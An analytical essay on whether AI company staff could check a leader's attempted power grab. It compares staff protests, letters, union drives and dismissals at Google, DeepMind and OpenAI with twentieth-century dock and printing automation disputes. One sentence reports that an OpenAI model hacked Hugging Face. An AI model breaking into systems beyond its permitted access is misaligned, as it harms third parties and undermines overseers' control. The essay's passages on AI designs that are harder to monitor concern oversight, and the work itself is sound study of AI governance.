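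The opposing view is that leaders will keep only the loyal. They could do this without firing anyone, by giving access to the most important systems to people who had never complained and having the others work on something else until they got bored and left. Open letters would make this easier because the signatures identify the objectors. Employees who had hidden their doubts would be more likely to be kept, but they would also be the least used to voicing them.

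Leaders could also win over able critics by promoting them. Hirschman argued that raising a talented few from the lower classes can make upper-class rule more secure than strict separation would, and mentioned the adoption of promising children into upper-class families in Tokugawa Japan. An engineer promoted into the inner circle has more to lose, and her old colleagues are left without a possible organiser.

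The two views differ mainly on who ends up in the small group, which depends on whether the leaders can choose among several people for each remaining task. The pessimistic view seems more likely to be right, because AI will probably make it easier to replace one specialist with another, and the OpenAI departures suggest that critics leave even when nobody pushes them out. But the departures were only eight people from one company, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

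Better evidence would come from comparing the staff who keep access to critical systems with colleagues in similar jobs who lose it. If 20% of eligible staff had openly objected to something, a fairly chosen group of 50 would include about ten objectors. The probability of finding two or fewer by chance would be roughly 1 in 800. Even that result might have an innocent explanation, such as AI having already taken over the work most objectors did, so the comparison should be between people who do the same work. Repeating coin-toss surveys as the group shrank could also show whether the share of people who would privately refuse was falling.

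It would help to know how many people could fill each essential post, and whether small groups with real power to refuse an improper order used it more often than large ones. The optimistic view would gain support if objectors kept their places and small groups refused more often. Whether objectors kept their places has to be checked early, because the comparison becomes less informative as the group shrinks. If 20% of staff were objectors, a fair selection of ten people would include none about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so their absence would be weak evidence of unfair selection.

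## What AI company staff have won and lost since 2018

AI company staff have signed letters, resigned and occupied offices, and once nearly all of one company's staff threatened to leave. Most of these disputes took place at Google or OpenAI, and several were about military contracts. They are the closest record there is of what AI staff do when they object to a decision by the people in charge, though none of them involved an attempted power grab.

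| Case | What staff wanted | How many took part | What they did or threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google to leave a Pentagon AI project | About 4,000 | Signed a letter; about a dozen resigned | Google left in 2019 |
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Sam Altman's return and the board's resignation | About 95% of staff | Threatened to move to Microsoft | Altman returned within five days |
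| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Google to end a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens | Occupied offices | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse some military uses | Hundreds | Signed a letter | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
| Letter on classified work, 2026 | Google to refuse classified military work | More than 600 | Signed a letter | Google made the deal |
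| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | US support for tools to pace AI development | More than 1,200 | Signed a letter | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Union recognition and a say over military work | About 1,200 staff would be covered | Applied for recognition; considered research strikes | Undecided in early December |

### Military contracts

After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company withdrew from it the following year. Google also publicly committed not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

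Google's withdrawal from Maven is probably the clearest victory AI staff have won over their own leaders, but it achieved less than it seemed to at the time. Maven continued without Google because the protesters had leverage over only one of the Pentagon's possible suppliers. The US has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In February 2025, Google also quietly removed its commitment on weapons from its website.

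Staff who protested against Project Nimbus did much worse. Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Maven was reportedly worth only a few million dollars to Google at first, so it was much cheaper to give up.

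The dismissals did draw attention to the contract. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, first learned of Nimbus because of them, as HR NEWS reported in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The London office had no campaign and she was unsure what else to do, so she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to work. Later, a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with people organising a union. By February 2026 she was helping to run a demonstration outside the office.

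That same month, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept limits on both uses. In April, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google has well over 100,000 employees, and more than 600 of them signed a letter opposing the deal.

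Even if all 600 had resigned, Google could still have supplied the Pentagon, because the models already existed. Anthropic's experience also gave other companies a reason to ignore their staff. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products and called it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Anthropic had shown that an AI company could refuse, but its leaders had chosen to do so, while staff at Google and OpenAI were asking unwilling leaders to take a similar risk.

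### The revolt that restored Sam Altman

The OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return in November 2023 had a much stronger threat. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, and they wrote in their letter that they might accept. If they had gone, nearly everyone who could build OpenAI's next model would have been working for Microsoft. Within days, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

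OpenAI's board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but it could not use it without the staff's support. This is the clearest example of how much power AI researchers can have over the people formally in charge of them.

Microsoft's offer also made it unusually easy to join in, because an employee could expect to keep working on AI with the same colleagues and leader. Staying out may have been riskier, since it could have left her at a company with few people and nearly worthless shares.

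Staff who opposed a chief executive would probably not have all of these advantages. A rival might offer them jobs but would be less likely to hire everyone at once. The chief executive would also still control their access to the company's systems and communication channels. In 2023 the most popular leader at OpenAI was on the staff's side. A leader attempting a power grab could use that kind of popularity against a board that tried to stop them.

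OpenAI also had about 770 employees then. By July 2026, LinkedIn listed 10,473, so a revolt by the same share of staff would need almost 10,000 people. The company might still depend on a few hundred of them, but those people would need to know that they were the ones it depended on.

### The letter on pacing AI development

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of several AI companies, appeared in late July 2026. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

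The letter does not ask for a slowdown now, and it asks nothing of the signers' employers. It also does not say that anyone will stop work if the government does nothing.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication. Jack Clark's figure of about 1,337 is a later one. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen.

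Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quoted, compared an early count of the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares probably understate support among researchers. The staff totals presumably include people in sales, recruitment and other jobs, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. OpenAI's count later rose to 394, or about 3.8% of its listed staff.

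thezvi praised the letter's careful wording. It separates preparing to slow AI development from actually slowing it, says "pacing" instead of "pause", and leaves out the worst dangers some signers fear. These choices let people with very different views sign the same text. They also mean that a signature reveals little about what the signer would do in a dispute with her employer.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and one of the signers, said that the letter helps create common knowledge. He is probably right, since the list of signers was public, and seeing it might make it easier to talk about a research strike at lunch. Staff learned that many of their colleagues wanted the government to prepare for rapid progress, but they still did not know whether those colleagues would refuse a chief executive's order. A chief executive planning a power grab could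 have signed the letter without hesitation, and might even have welcomed limits that applied to rivals.

The letter may still have influenced the companies. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The letter's effect on this promise is hard to judge, because an OpenAI model had already hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, giving OpenAI other reasons to accept more scrutiny.

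### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. A recognised union negotiates for everyone in an agreed group of staff, including people who haven't joined. The organisers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries and to restore its old commitment on weapons. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

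At DeepMind, 98% of CWU members backed the bid to unionise. Several headlines reported this as a vote by Google's AI workers, but Fortune (2026) noted that there had been no vote among employees in general. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the members' colleagues supported the union.

Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called this a historic first, while a Google spokeswoman quoted in LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* called it "a standard next step". Reuters reported that the offer allowed 20 working days for talks, which the parties could extend, and delayed any attempt to force recognition. In November the unions sought to force recognition by applying to the Central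 Arbitration Committee, the independent body that decides such cases.

This case is separate from the same unions' earlier application for recognition at Google UK, for which the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) page appeared in November 2025. It is also separate from the access agreement that Google made with a third union, Prospect, in November 2026. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* reported that the agreement lets Prospect meet Google's UK staff and encourage them to join. It covers about 7,000 people but excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*.

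Reports put the DeepMind bargaining unit at "around 1,000" or "at least 1,000" staff in May and 1,200 in December. These figures are compatible because the earlier ones were approximations or minimums. The December figure, from Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), could still change, because the Central Arbitration Committee decides the unit if the employer and union can't agree on one. It did so in 13 cases in the year covered by its *CAC Annual Report 2025 26*, and accepted the union's proposal in nine of them.

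A ballot was likely in early December but not assured. In May, DeepMind had told staff only that the talks could lead to a formal vote within months, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. By 1 December, Steinhorn was writing about an upcoming election. Before a ballot, the Central Arbitration Committee has to accept the application and the parties have to settle the bargaining unit, according to the committee's *CAC Annual Report 2024 25*. The committee accepts most applications and can grant recognition without a ballot if most of the unit already belongs to the union.

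To win a ballot, the unions would need more votes for recognition than against it. The organisers hoped that over half of the 1,200 staff would vote. If exactly half did, 301 votes, about a quarter of the unit, would be enough. But that would be a weak basis for a strike if the other three quarters kept working.

The procedure can also be slow. CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at a single Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee ruled in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to recognition there (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). If the DeepMind case took as long, it would end around December 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human researchers by then, so the union could win the right to negotiate for people whose work Google no longer needed.

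Union recognition might not give the organisers what they most want. The unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC understood that business strategy and corporate governance fell outside collective bargaining. According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on. A union could still help staff to meet, share information and plan a strike, even if Google never agreed to discuss military contracts with it.

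Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promised that Google would not receive the names of people who signed. This might help staff organise, since they could show the unions how many of them supported recognition without exposing themselves to their managers.

### Plans for a research strike

DeepMind staff in several countries have considered a research strike on core products such as Gemini, but nobody appears to have held one yet. In December, Liguori said she was not suggesting that a strike was close.

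The day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, in what she called a personal sick-out, but one person's absence was unlikely to change the company's decision. She resigned in October, and afterwards regretted that she and her colleagues had relied on petitions. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said.

Liguori still thinks researchers have a lot of leverage, because systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and the companies "cannot afford strikes". Her argument applies more directly to a general strike than to a research strike, whose participants would stop improving models but might keep the existing ones running. A research strike would mostly worry leaders who feared falling behind a rival, since customers might take months to notice that Gemini's successor was late.

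The DeepMind organisers see this leverage as temporary. Employees told Steinhorn that they should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable too. They also said that DeepMind's personnel managers worry about people leaving, and that the company has had no layoffs in years. Steinhorn spoke mainly to union supporters, so their account may be optimistic, though DeepMind's reluctance to lose people is consistent with what competitors pay for researchers.

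If only the London staff went on strike, Google could move some of the work elsewhere, since DeepMind has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe. A bargaining unit of 1,200 would be about 12% of DeepMind's staff, based on LinkedIn's count of 10,219 employees. London houses much of DeepMind's research, so a strike there would be disproportionately disruptive, but colleagues elsewhere would probably have to join before it could stop a new model.

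A research strike would also be hard to detect. An engineer who fixed small bugs for a week could be striking, or she could have many small bugs to fix. Her manager would struggle to prove that she was striking, which protects her, but her colleagues might not know that she had joined them, so the organisers would need some way to count participants. They would also have to decide whether supervising AI agents counts as improving the model, because researchers who wrote no code themselves but kept approving the agents' work might hardly delay anything.

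The organisers took some inspiration from Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which had no single leader, and those who spoke to Steinhorn stayed anonymous. This makes it harder for Google to stop the campaign by firing or promoting one person. It might also make it harder to call a strike, since staff would need to know whose announcement to trust.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

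In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. The accusations against them concerned confidential information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, replied to these accusations in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company:

| Accusation | Their reply |
|---|---|
| They leaked news of AI designs that would be harder to monitor | They weren't the source, and the article undermined their own work |
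| Korbak dealt improperly with outsiders | He was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Balesni dealt improperly with outsiders | He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Wang read an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes |
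| They shared a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they think it rests on a mistaken assumption |

The two sides seem to disagree mostly about permission and intent. The three former employees accept that they worked closely with outsiders and that Wang opened a sensitive message. OpenAI would have had good reason to dismiss people who knowingly leaked its secrets or read an executive's private email. If the three are right, OpenAI dismissed them for mistakes or for ordinary parts of their jobs. They wrote their letter in their own defence, so it can't establish which version is true.

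The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was justified. A researcher who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure what is still safe to do. She might stop calling a colleague at METR, or wait for written approval before sharing a worrying test result. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak and work as they used to, and they ask OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

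All three had connections through their work that could help staff at different companies act together. Korbak worked with outside investigators, Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models monitorable, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. A new employee would need time to build such relationships, but this doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed the three to prevent collective action.

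### Contracts that forbid criticism for life

Some researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain have contracts that forbid them from ever criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, raised the clause through a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September 2026, but he said nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work, and on 21 October he published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. On the same day, Liguori told the BBC about her restrictions.

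Other employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November, Google said it had stopped including the lifelong restriction in new employees' contracts.

Staff had won a concession in nine days without a strike, but existing contracts did not change. An executive's assurance is also weaker than a contract change, because a later executive could withdraw it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that staff also wanted Google to remove the clause from current contracts. By December, Steinhorn reported that the company was considering this.

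British law already bars employers from using such clauses to prevent a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and tend to show a failure such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. One employee suspected that Google could not enforce the clause but feared it would silence colleagues anyway.

The legal protection would be most useful to someone with evidence of a crime. It might not cover an engineer who knew only that executives had begun using a model without logs. Her warning might be the most important one anyone outside the company could receive, but she might not be able to say which law the executives had broken. A lifelong ban on criticism could keep her quiet while she looked for better evidence.

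### How much the record reveals about a power grab

Staff used their greatest leverage to restore a chief executive whom a board had removed. They mostly failed when they tried to restrain their leaders over military contracts, and the commitment they won in 2018 lasted only until 2025. These cases are weak evidence that AI staff would do little to stop a power grab.

Objecting to a military contract is very different from objecting to an attempt to seize a country. The contracts were legal, as far as anyone has shown, and many AI researchers think their governments should have good AI. Some would never sign a letter against the Pentagon but would be appalled if their chief executive tried to replace an elected government.

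The contract disputes also hardly tested what a walkout could achieve. Dozens of people held sit-ins over Nimbus and a few resigned over Maven, but nearly everyone else kept working. Staff might have signed a letter about a cloud contract and done nothing more whether or not they would walk out over a power grab, so the failure of these letters is very weak evidence about whether they would.

Public disputes are also an incomplete record of staff leverage. If an executive drops a plan because she expects her best researchers to quit, there may be no letter or protest to count. DeepMind's avoidance of layoffs could be a small example. Employees who object privately and then give up also leave no record, so it is unclear whether including the missing cases would make staff look more or less powerful.

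The OpenAI revolt is both the best evidence that AI staff can act together and the most worrying case, because a popular chief executive accused of a power grab could claim that the accusers were the ones seizing control. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to Amodei, calling them "Dario-pilled", but also said some of them were interested in organising because they feared governance changes that would centralise power. This is gossip from a competitor, but if it is accurate, the two attitudes could divide the staff just when they needed to act together.

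Past disputes will also become a less reliable guide as automation advances, because the threat to quit that worked at OpenAI in 2023 might fail once AI can do most of the work.

These cases may be better evidence about gradual changes than about an open power grab. Google removed its commitment on weapons in February 2025, and DeepMind's London staff demanded it back in a union campaign 15 months later. Kirsch signed his lifelong ban on criticism in 2024, and some of his colleagues did not discover that they had signed the same ban until he and Liguori spoke out in October 2026.

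## How printers and dock workers bargained over machines that replaced them

Several times in the twentieth century, printers and dock workers faced employers who were preparing to operate without them, a situation that none of the disputes at Google or OpenAI illustrates. Dock workers on the US West Coast in 1960 and newspaper printers in New York in 1974 agreed to new machines in return for money and job guarantees. Press operators at the Washington Post in 1975 and print workers at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers in 1986 went on strike after their employers had spent months or years preparing for a strike.

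For AI staff, the facts that matter about each dispute are which operations the employer could run without the workers on the day of the conflict, what the workers knew about that, when they acted, and what they got.

### The dock workers who sold their rules

In the 1950s, members of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had a lot of control over how cargo moved through the Pacific ports. They refused to lift more than 2,100 pounds of many common goods at a time. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to come off it, touch the pier and go onto another pallet before loading. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes how each hold had a crew of eight even when four were enough, so four often played cards while the others worked.

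The West Coast dock workers' union had resisted new machinery, but in 1957 it studied the issue and concluded that it could probably accept the machines and still protect its members. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports that trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo away from ships. The union also feared that the government might step in if it refused to change, and its president, Harry Bridges, thought it could not resist indefinitely.

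The employers almost certainly couldn't have run the ports without the union in 1960. Even in 1971, when containers were replacing loose cargo, a strike closed the Pacific ports.

In October 1960, after about three years of talks, the union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for the employers. The employers could bring in machines, change working methods and stop hiring men they didn't need, as long as the work stayed safe and didn't become onerous. In return, they agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

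The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964) reprinted the two sides' joint explanation of how this would protect the men:

- The employers promised not to lay anyone off.
- The two sides had stopped registering new men in 1958, and about 4% of the workforce died or retired each year.
- A man could retire at 62 on $220 a month, or work until 65 and collect $7,920.
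- If mechanisation still pushed average earnings below 35 hours' pay a week, the fund would make up the difference.

The text of the deal, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), was less generous. It covered only men who were already fully registered, and it expired on 1 July 1966. If the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. The employers were paying for fewer strikes as well as new methods. The union promised that its members would keep working during disputes, except over genuine dangers to health and safety. If they stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

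Over a third of the members who voted opposed the deal. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the docks, argued that his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited. Carlsson estimates that the first contract saved employers about $200 million. If so, the workers' fund came to roughly 15% of the savings.

### Whether the dock guarantees held

The promise not to lay anyone off seems to have held. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) lists 16,428 ILWU dock workers on the US Pacific coast in 1958 and 11,401 in 1975. If 4% had left each year and nobody had joined, only about 8,200 would have remained in 1975 (16,428 × 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 8,200), so the employers could have shrunk the workforce this much without dismissing anybody.

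The 35-hour guarantee was hardly tested. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and Keesling's figures show total hours of dock work rising from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. At the end of 1966, the fund paid out its unused money, about $1,223 each to 8,726 longshoremen. That comes to $10.7 million, almost as much as the $11 million that the employers had paid for the working rules and the fund had held to cover the guarantee.

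The next contract, signed in July 1966, dropped the wage guarantee and raised the payment on retirement to $13,000. The exchange benefited men close to retirement but left everybody else worse off. In their joint explanation, the two sides had expected productivity after 1966 to rise no faster than men left the industry. But containers then arrived in large numbers, just after the guarantee meant for such a change had expired. Tons handled per hour rose by 40% between 1960 and 1966 and by nearly 90% over the next five years. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* says containers cut the dock work needed for a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850.

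The dock workers did get another guarantee, because they could still close the ports. They struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, and the employers agreed to guarantee fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week, but capped their liability at $5.2 million a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1974 *Wage Chronology* adds that the employers agreed to pay a tax on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked near the ports. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal that May.

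The union had kept this leverage partly because the 1960 deal gave its members the right to operate the new machines, according to the Online Archive of California. A much smaller workforce could therefore still stop the cargo. Decades later, the employers had to bargain again when they wanted to automate whole terminals. The union agreed in return for substantial benefits, and the employers could begin in 2008, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*.

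Some of the people hurt by the 1960 deal had no share in it. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, which is very critical of Bridges, says the speed-up mainly affected work in the ships' holds, much of it done by partly registered men and casual labourers. The fully registered men had sold the rules that protected them all. By 1966, many fully registered men were unhappy too, and 42% of those on the coast voted against the new contract.

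### The New York printers' guarantee

Most New York newspaper printers set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal. For years their union, Typographical Union No. 6, could keep computers out of the composing room. In the mid-1960s, the New York Post installed a computer that could in theory prepare text ten times as fast as a Linotype operator, according to Time's *A Concession to Dolly*. The union demanded half the savings on wages, and the publisher got rid of the computer, Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported. In 1965, the city's newspapers bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation, according to the newsletter *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*.

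The union's leader, Bertram Powers, wanted to find out how long this power would last. In September 1973, according to History of Information, he disguised himself as an apprentice and went to a trade show to look at a machine that set type photographically. He asked a salesman whether it was worthwhile, and the salesman replied that it was worthwhile enough to make unionised printers irrelevant.

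The following May, the printers went on strike at the Daily News and found that the paper could print two million copies a day without them.

On 29 July 1974, the publishers of the New York Times and the Daily News reached a deal with their printers. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports that the publishers could now automate typesetting but had to guarantee the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times. Union members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*.

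Powers traded away the union's veto about two months after the Daily News had shown that it could print without the printers, which meant the veto might soon be worth little. It is not obvious why the publishers still agreed to the guarantee in return. The union's consent was probably still worth something, because getting a paper out during a strike is harder and riskier than using the same machines every day with everyone's cooperation. The Times may also have been less ready than the Daily News to print without the printers, and the guarantee would cost less every year as printers retired.

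There is less evidence on whether the guarantee held for the printers than for the dock workers. The Times printed its last Linotype issue in July 1978, so many printers needed the guarantee long before the contract ended in 1985. History of Information calls it a lifetime guarantee, which suggests it was meant to outlast the contract.

Even if the publishers kept every promise, the printers had lost most of their power. A printer at the Times in 1980 still had a secure income, but he could no longer stop the paper by leaving his Linotype.

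### The Washington Post trains its managers

The pressmen at the Washington Post still had a lot of leverage in the early 1970s, so the paper prepared for a strike by training other people to do the pressmen's work. Its managers admitted at a news conference in October 1975 that they had been preparing for two years, according to Fifth Estate's *Strike & Sabotage at Wash. Post*. Executives and non-union employees had learned to run the presses, many of them at a school in Oklahoma City that about 200 newspapers had set up. The Post also had its own training site in northern Virginia, according to Washington Area Spark's *The Washington Post Strike at the Crossroads, December 1975* (2012).

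Managers said the Post could have "parity at the bargaining table" only if it could publish during a strike. This may well have been true, but a company that wanted to get rid of the union would have trained the same people and could have given the same reason.

Accounts differ on how secret the training was. The Militant, a socialist newspaper that supported the strike, reported that the owners secretly sent more than 100 people to Oklahoma. *Striking pressmen arrested at AFL-CIO headquarters*, a caption to a photograph of the dispute, says the Post trained dozens openly from 1973 to 1975. Both could be partly right if the pressmen knew about the training but not how many people had taken it.

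The pressmen had other warnings. In an earlier dispute, managers had prepared an edition without the printers and got ready to run the presses themselves. HuffPost reports that Fred Solowey, a journalist who helped the pressmen, wrote in Washington City Paper that everyone knew the showdown would come in 1975.

The pressmen struck on 1 October, hours after their contract expired. Time's *Washington Luddites* reported that before leaving, some of them ripped wires from the control boxes and damaged or removed other parts of the paper's nine presses. They also set fires and beat up a foreman.

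The damage worked for a short time because the Post had trained people to run its presses but had hardly any working presses. For a while it printed copies at other newspapers' plants while outside engineers made repairs, and its own non-union staff ran whatever had been fixed, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. But the violence hurt the pressmen's cause, and the Post broke their union. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Lessons from a Washington Post labor dispute* (2019), a reporter's memoir, says the Post took full advantage of the violence and that the strike nearly destroyed the journalists' own union.

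The Militant reported that management wanted to cut the number of press operators by 30% on the smaller presses and 60% on the larger ones. The dock workers had sold similar crew-size rules in 1960. The pressmen might have got something for theirs in 1973, before the training began, but it is hard to know whether the Post would have made an offer.

### The plant at Wapping

Murdoch's company, News International, published the Sun, the News of the World, the Times and the Sunday Times. Its print workers could stop any edition, and they used this power for more than raising their pay. During the miners' strike of 1984–85, the Sun planned a front page with a picture that made the miners' leader, Arthur Scargill, appear to give a Nazi salute. The page appeared without the picture, which the Socialist Party's *1986 Wapping strike* attributes to the print workers' power to stop the presses.

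This is the closest any of the four groups came to restraining an owner's conduct. It also shows why people might not want workers to have such power, since some would see its use as censorship.

Meanwhile, News International was equipping a new plant at Wapping in east London. In March 1985 it announced that the plant would print a new 24-hour newspaper, later called the London Post, according to the Morning Star. The announcement gave the company a reason to install presses and recruit staff. The print unions went on negotiating over new technology and a possible move to Wapping. Tony Burke, a former local branch leader of one of the unions, said at a History & Policy forum (2011) that they negotiated in good faith while the company misled them. The company actually planned to print all four of its existing papers at Wapping with members of the electricians' union. It also arranged to distribute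 the papers by truck, which prevented the rail unions from blocking them.

Some workers had good reason to be suspicious. People inside the plant leaked staffing details for more than 500 employees. Others obtained plans to convert presses from the Sun's page size to that of the Times. By June visitors needed a special pass, and the company had added razor wire to the fences.

Most of these clues also fitted the cover story, since a new daily paper would need hundreds of staff and might use the larger format. But the company never let the unions inside the plant, according to CPBML, a communist group's website. An honest company could have answered many of their questions with a tour. The Socialist Party says that news of the electricians' role was also leaking out, but that the print unions' leaders did nothing.

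On 23 January 1986, the print workers voted by 82% to strike, and nearly 6,000 walked out the next day. The company dismissed about 5,500 of them, and that weekend it printed its Sunday papers at Wapping. Labour Affairs' *The Wapping Dispute* (2018) claims that 670 printers there could produce as many papers as 6,800 had before. The unions, facing bankruptcy, ended the strike after a year, according to Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)*.

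By the time the print workers walked out, they had no leverage, and their strike even saved the company money. Its lawyers had advised that workers dismissed while on strike could not claim redundancy pay or compensation for unfair dismissal. The online encyclopedia Surf Wiki puts the saving at an estimated £40 million, or about £7,300 for each person dismissed.

### What the four disputes have in common

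| Dispute | What the employer could run without them | What the workers knew | When they acted | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Probably very little | Their union had studied the machines | Years before most containers arrived | $29 million and no layoffs |
| New York printers, 1974 | At least the Daily News | Their leader had seen the machines, and a strike had failed | As the employers were becoming able to replace them | Guaranteed jobs for 1,785 people |
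| Washington Post, 1975 | A paper printed partly elsewhere, then its own presses | Managers were training | After two years of preparation | A broken union |
| Wapping, 1986 | All four newspapers | Leaks and rumours | After the plant was ready | About 5,500 dismissals |

The workers who bargained while the employer still wanted their consent did much better than those who waited for a fight, but four cases are too few to establish a rule. If timing made no difference, the two good outcomes would still go to the two groups that bargained early one time in six. The evidence is even weaker than that figure suggests, because these disputes are famous partly for how they ended.

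The Post's pressmen had plenty of warning about the preparations and still lost. Powers learned at about the same time that his members were becoming replaceable, and he used the knowledge to negotiate terms. He may have done so partly because he could offer the publishers the permission they wanted to automate, whereas the Post could train more people without asking anybody.

The employers' intentions may also explain the results. Tony Dubbins, who led one of the print unions at Wapping, argues in *Wapping was never about technology* that Murdoch's real aim was to break the unions, with the help of the government's new laws. If he is right, the unions might not have got good terms even if they had offered a deal earlier. The dock workers' employer was willing to pay, and a trade boom made its promises cheap to keep.

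The comparison with AI staff is weakest on what the workers wanted. They bargained over jobs and pay, which an employer can provide without giving up control, and both successful deals gave the employer more control over the work. Suppose AI researchers accepted a five-year job guarantee in return for letting AI systems approve changes to training code. They would keep their salaries but lose one of their best chances to notice or stop a power grab. For preserving that chance, the dock workers' right to operate the new machines is a much better model than their retirement payments.

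### Whether building the replacement gives earlier warning

Most of these workers ran the old process while other people designed the new one. Powers had to wear a disguise to see the machine that would replace his members. AI researchers build the systems that could replace them, so they should learn much earlier what those systems can do. They could also refuse to keep improving them, whereas the printers could only try to keep the machine out of the building.

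In 1985 the print unions at Wapping knew about the new technology because they were negotiating over it. The company hid who would use it, which papers it would print and how those papers would reach the shops. An AI researcher might similarly know everything about a model's abilities without knowing about a plan to run the company with it. The plan might involve a contract with another firm to maintain the computing clusters, or a small team that had practised restarting training runs without her, and neither would show up in the model's test results.

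Employers can also rehearse for a walkout. Decades before the 1974 contract, the New York Times hired 350 typists and other extra staff, at about $20,000 a week, to practise publishing without its printers. Time's *Manhattan Project* reported that the newspaper produced a few hundred copies of a 48-page edition that looked almost normal. This was a small version of the walkout test, run while the printers were still at work. An AI company could run a similar rehearsal and describe it, perhaps truthfully, as emergency planning. Staff who heard the results would learn more about their leverage than they would from most measures of how much code AI writes.

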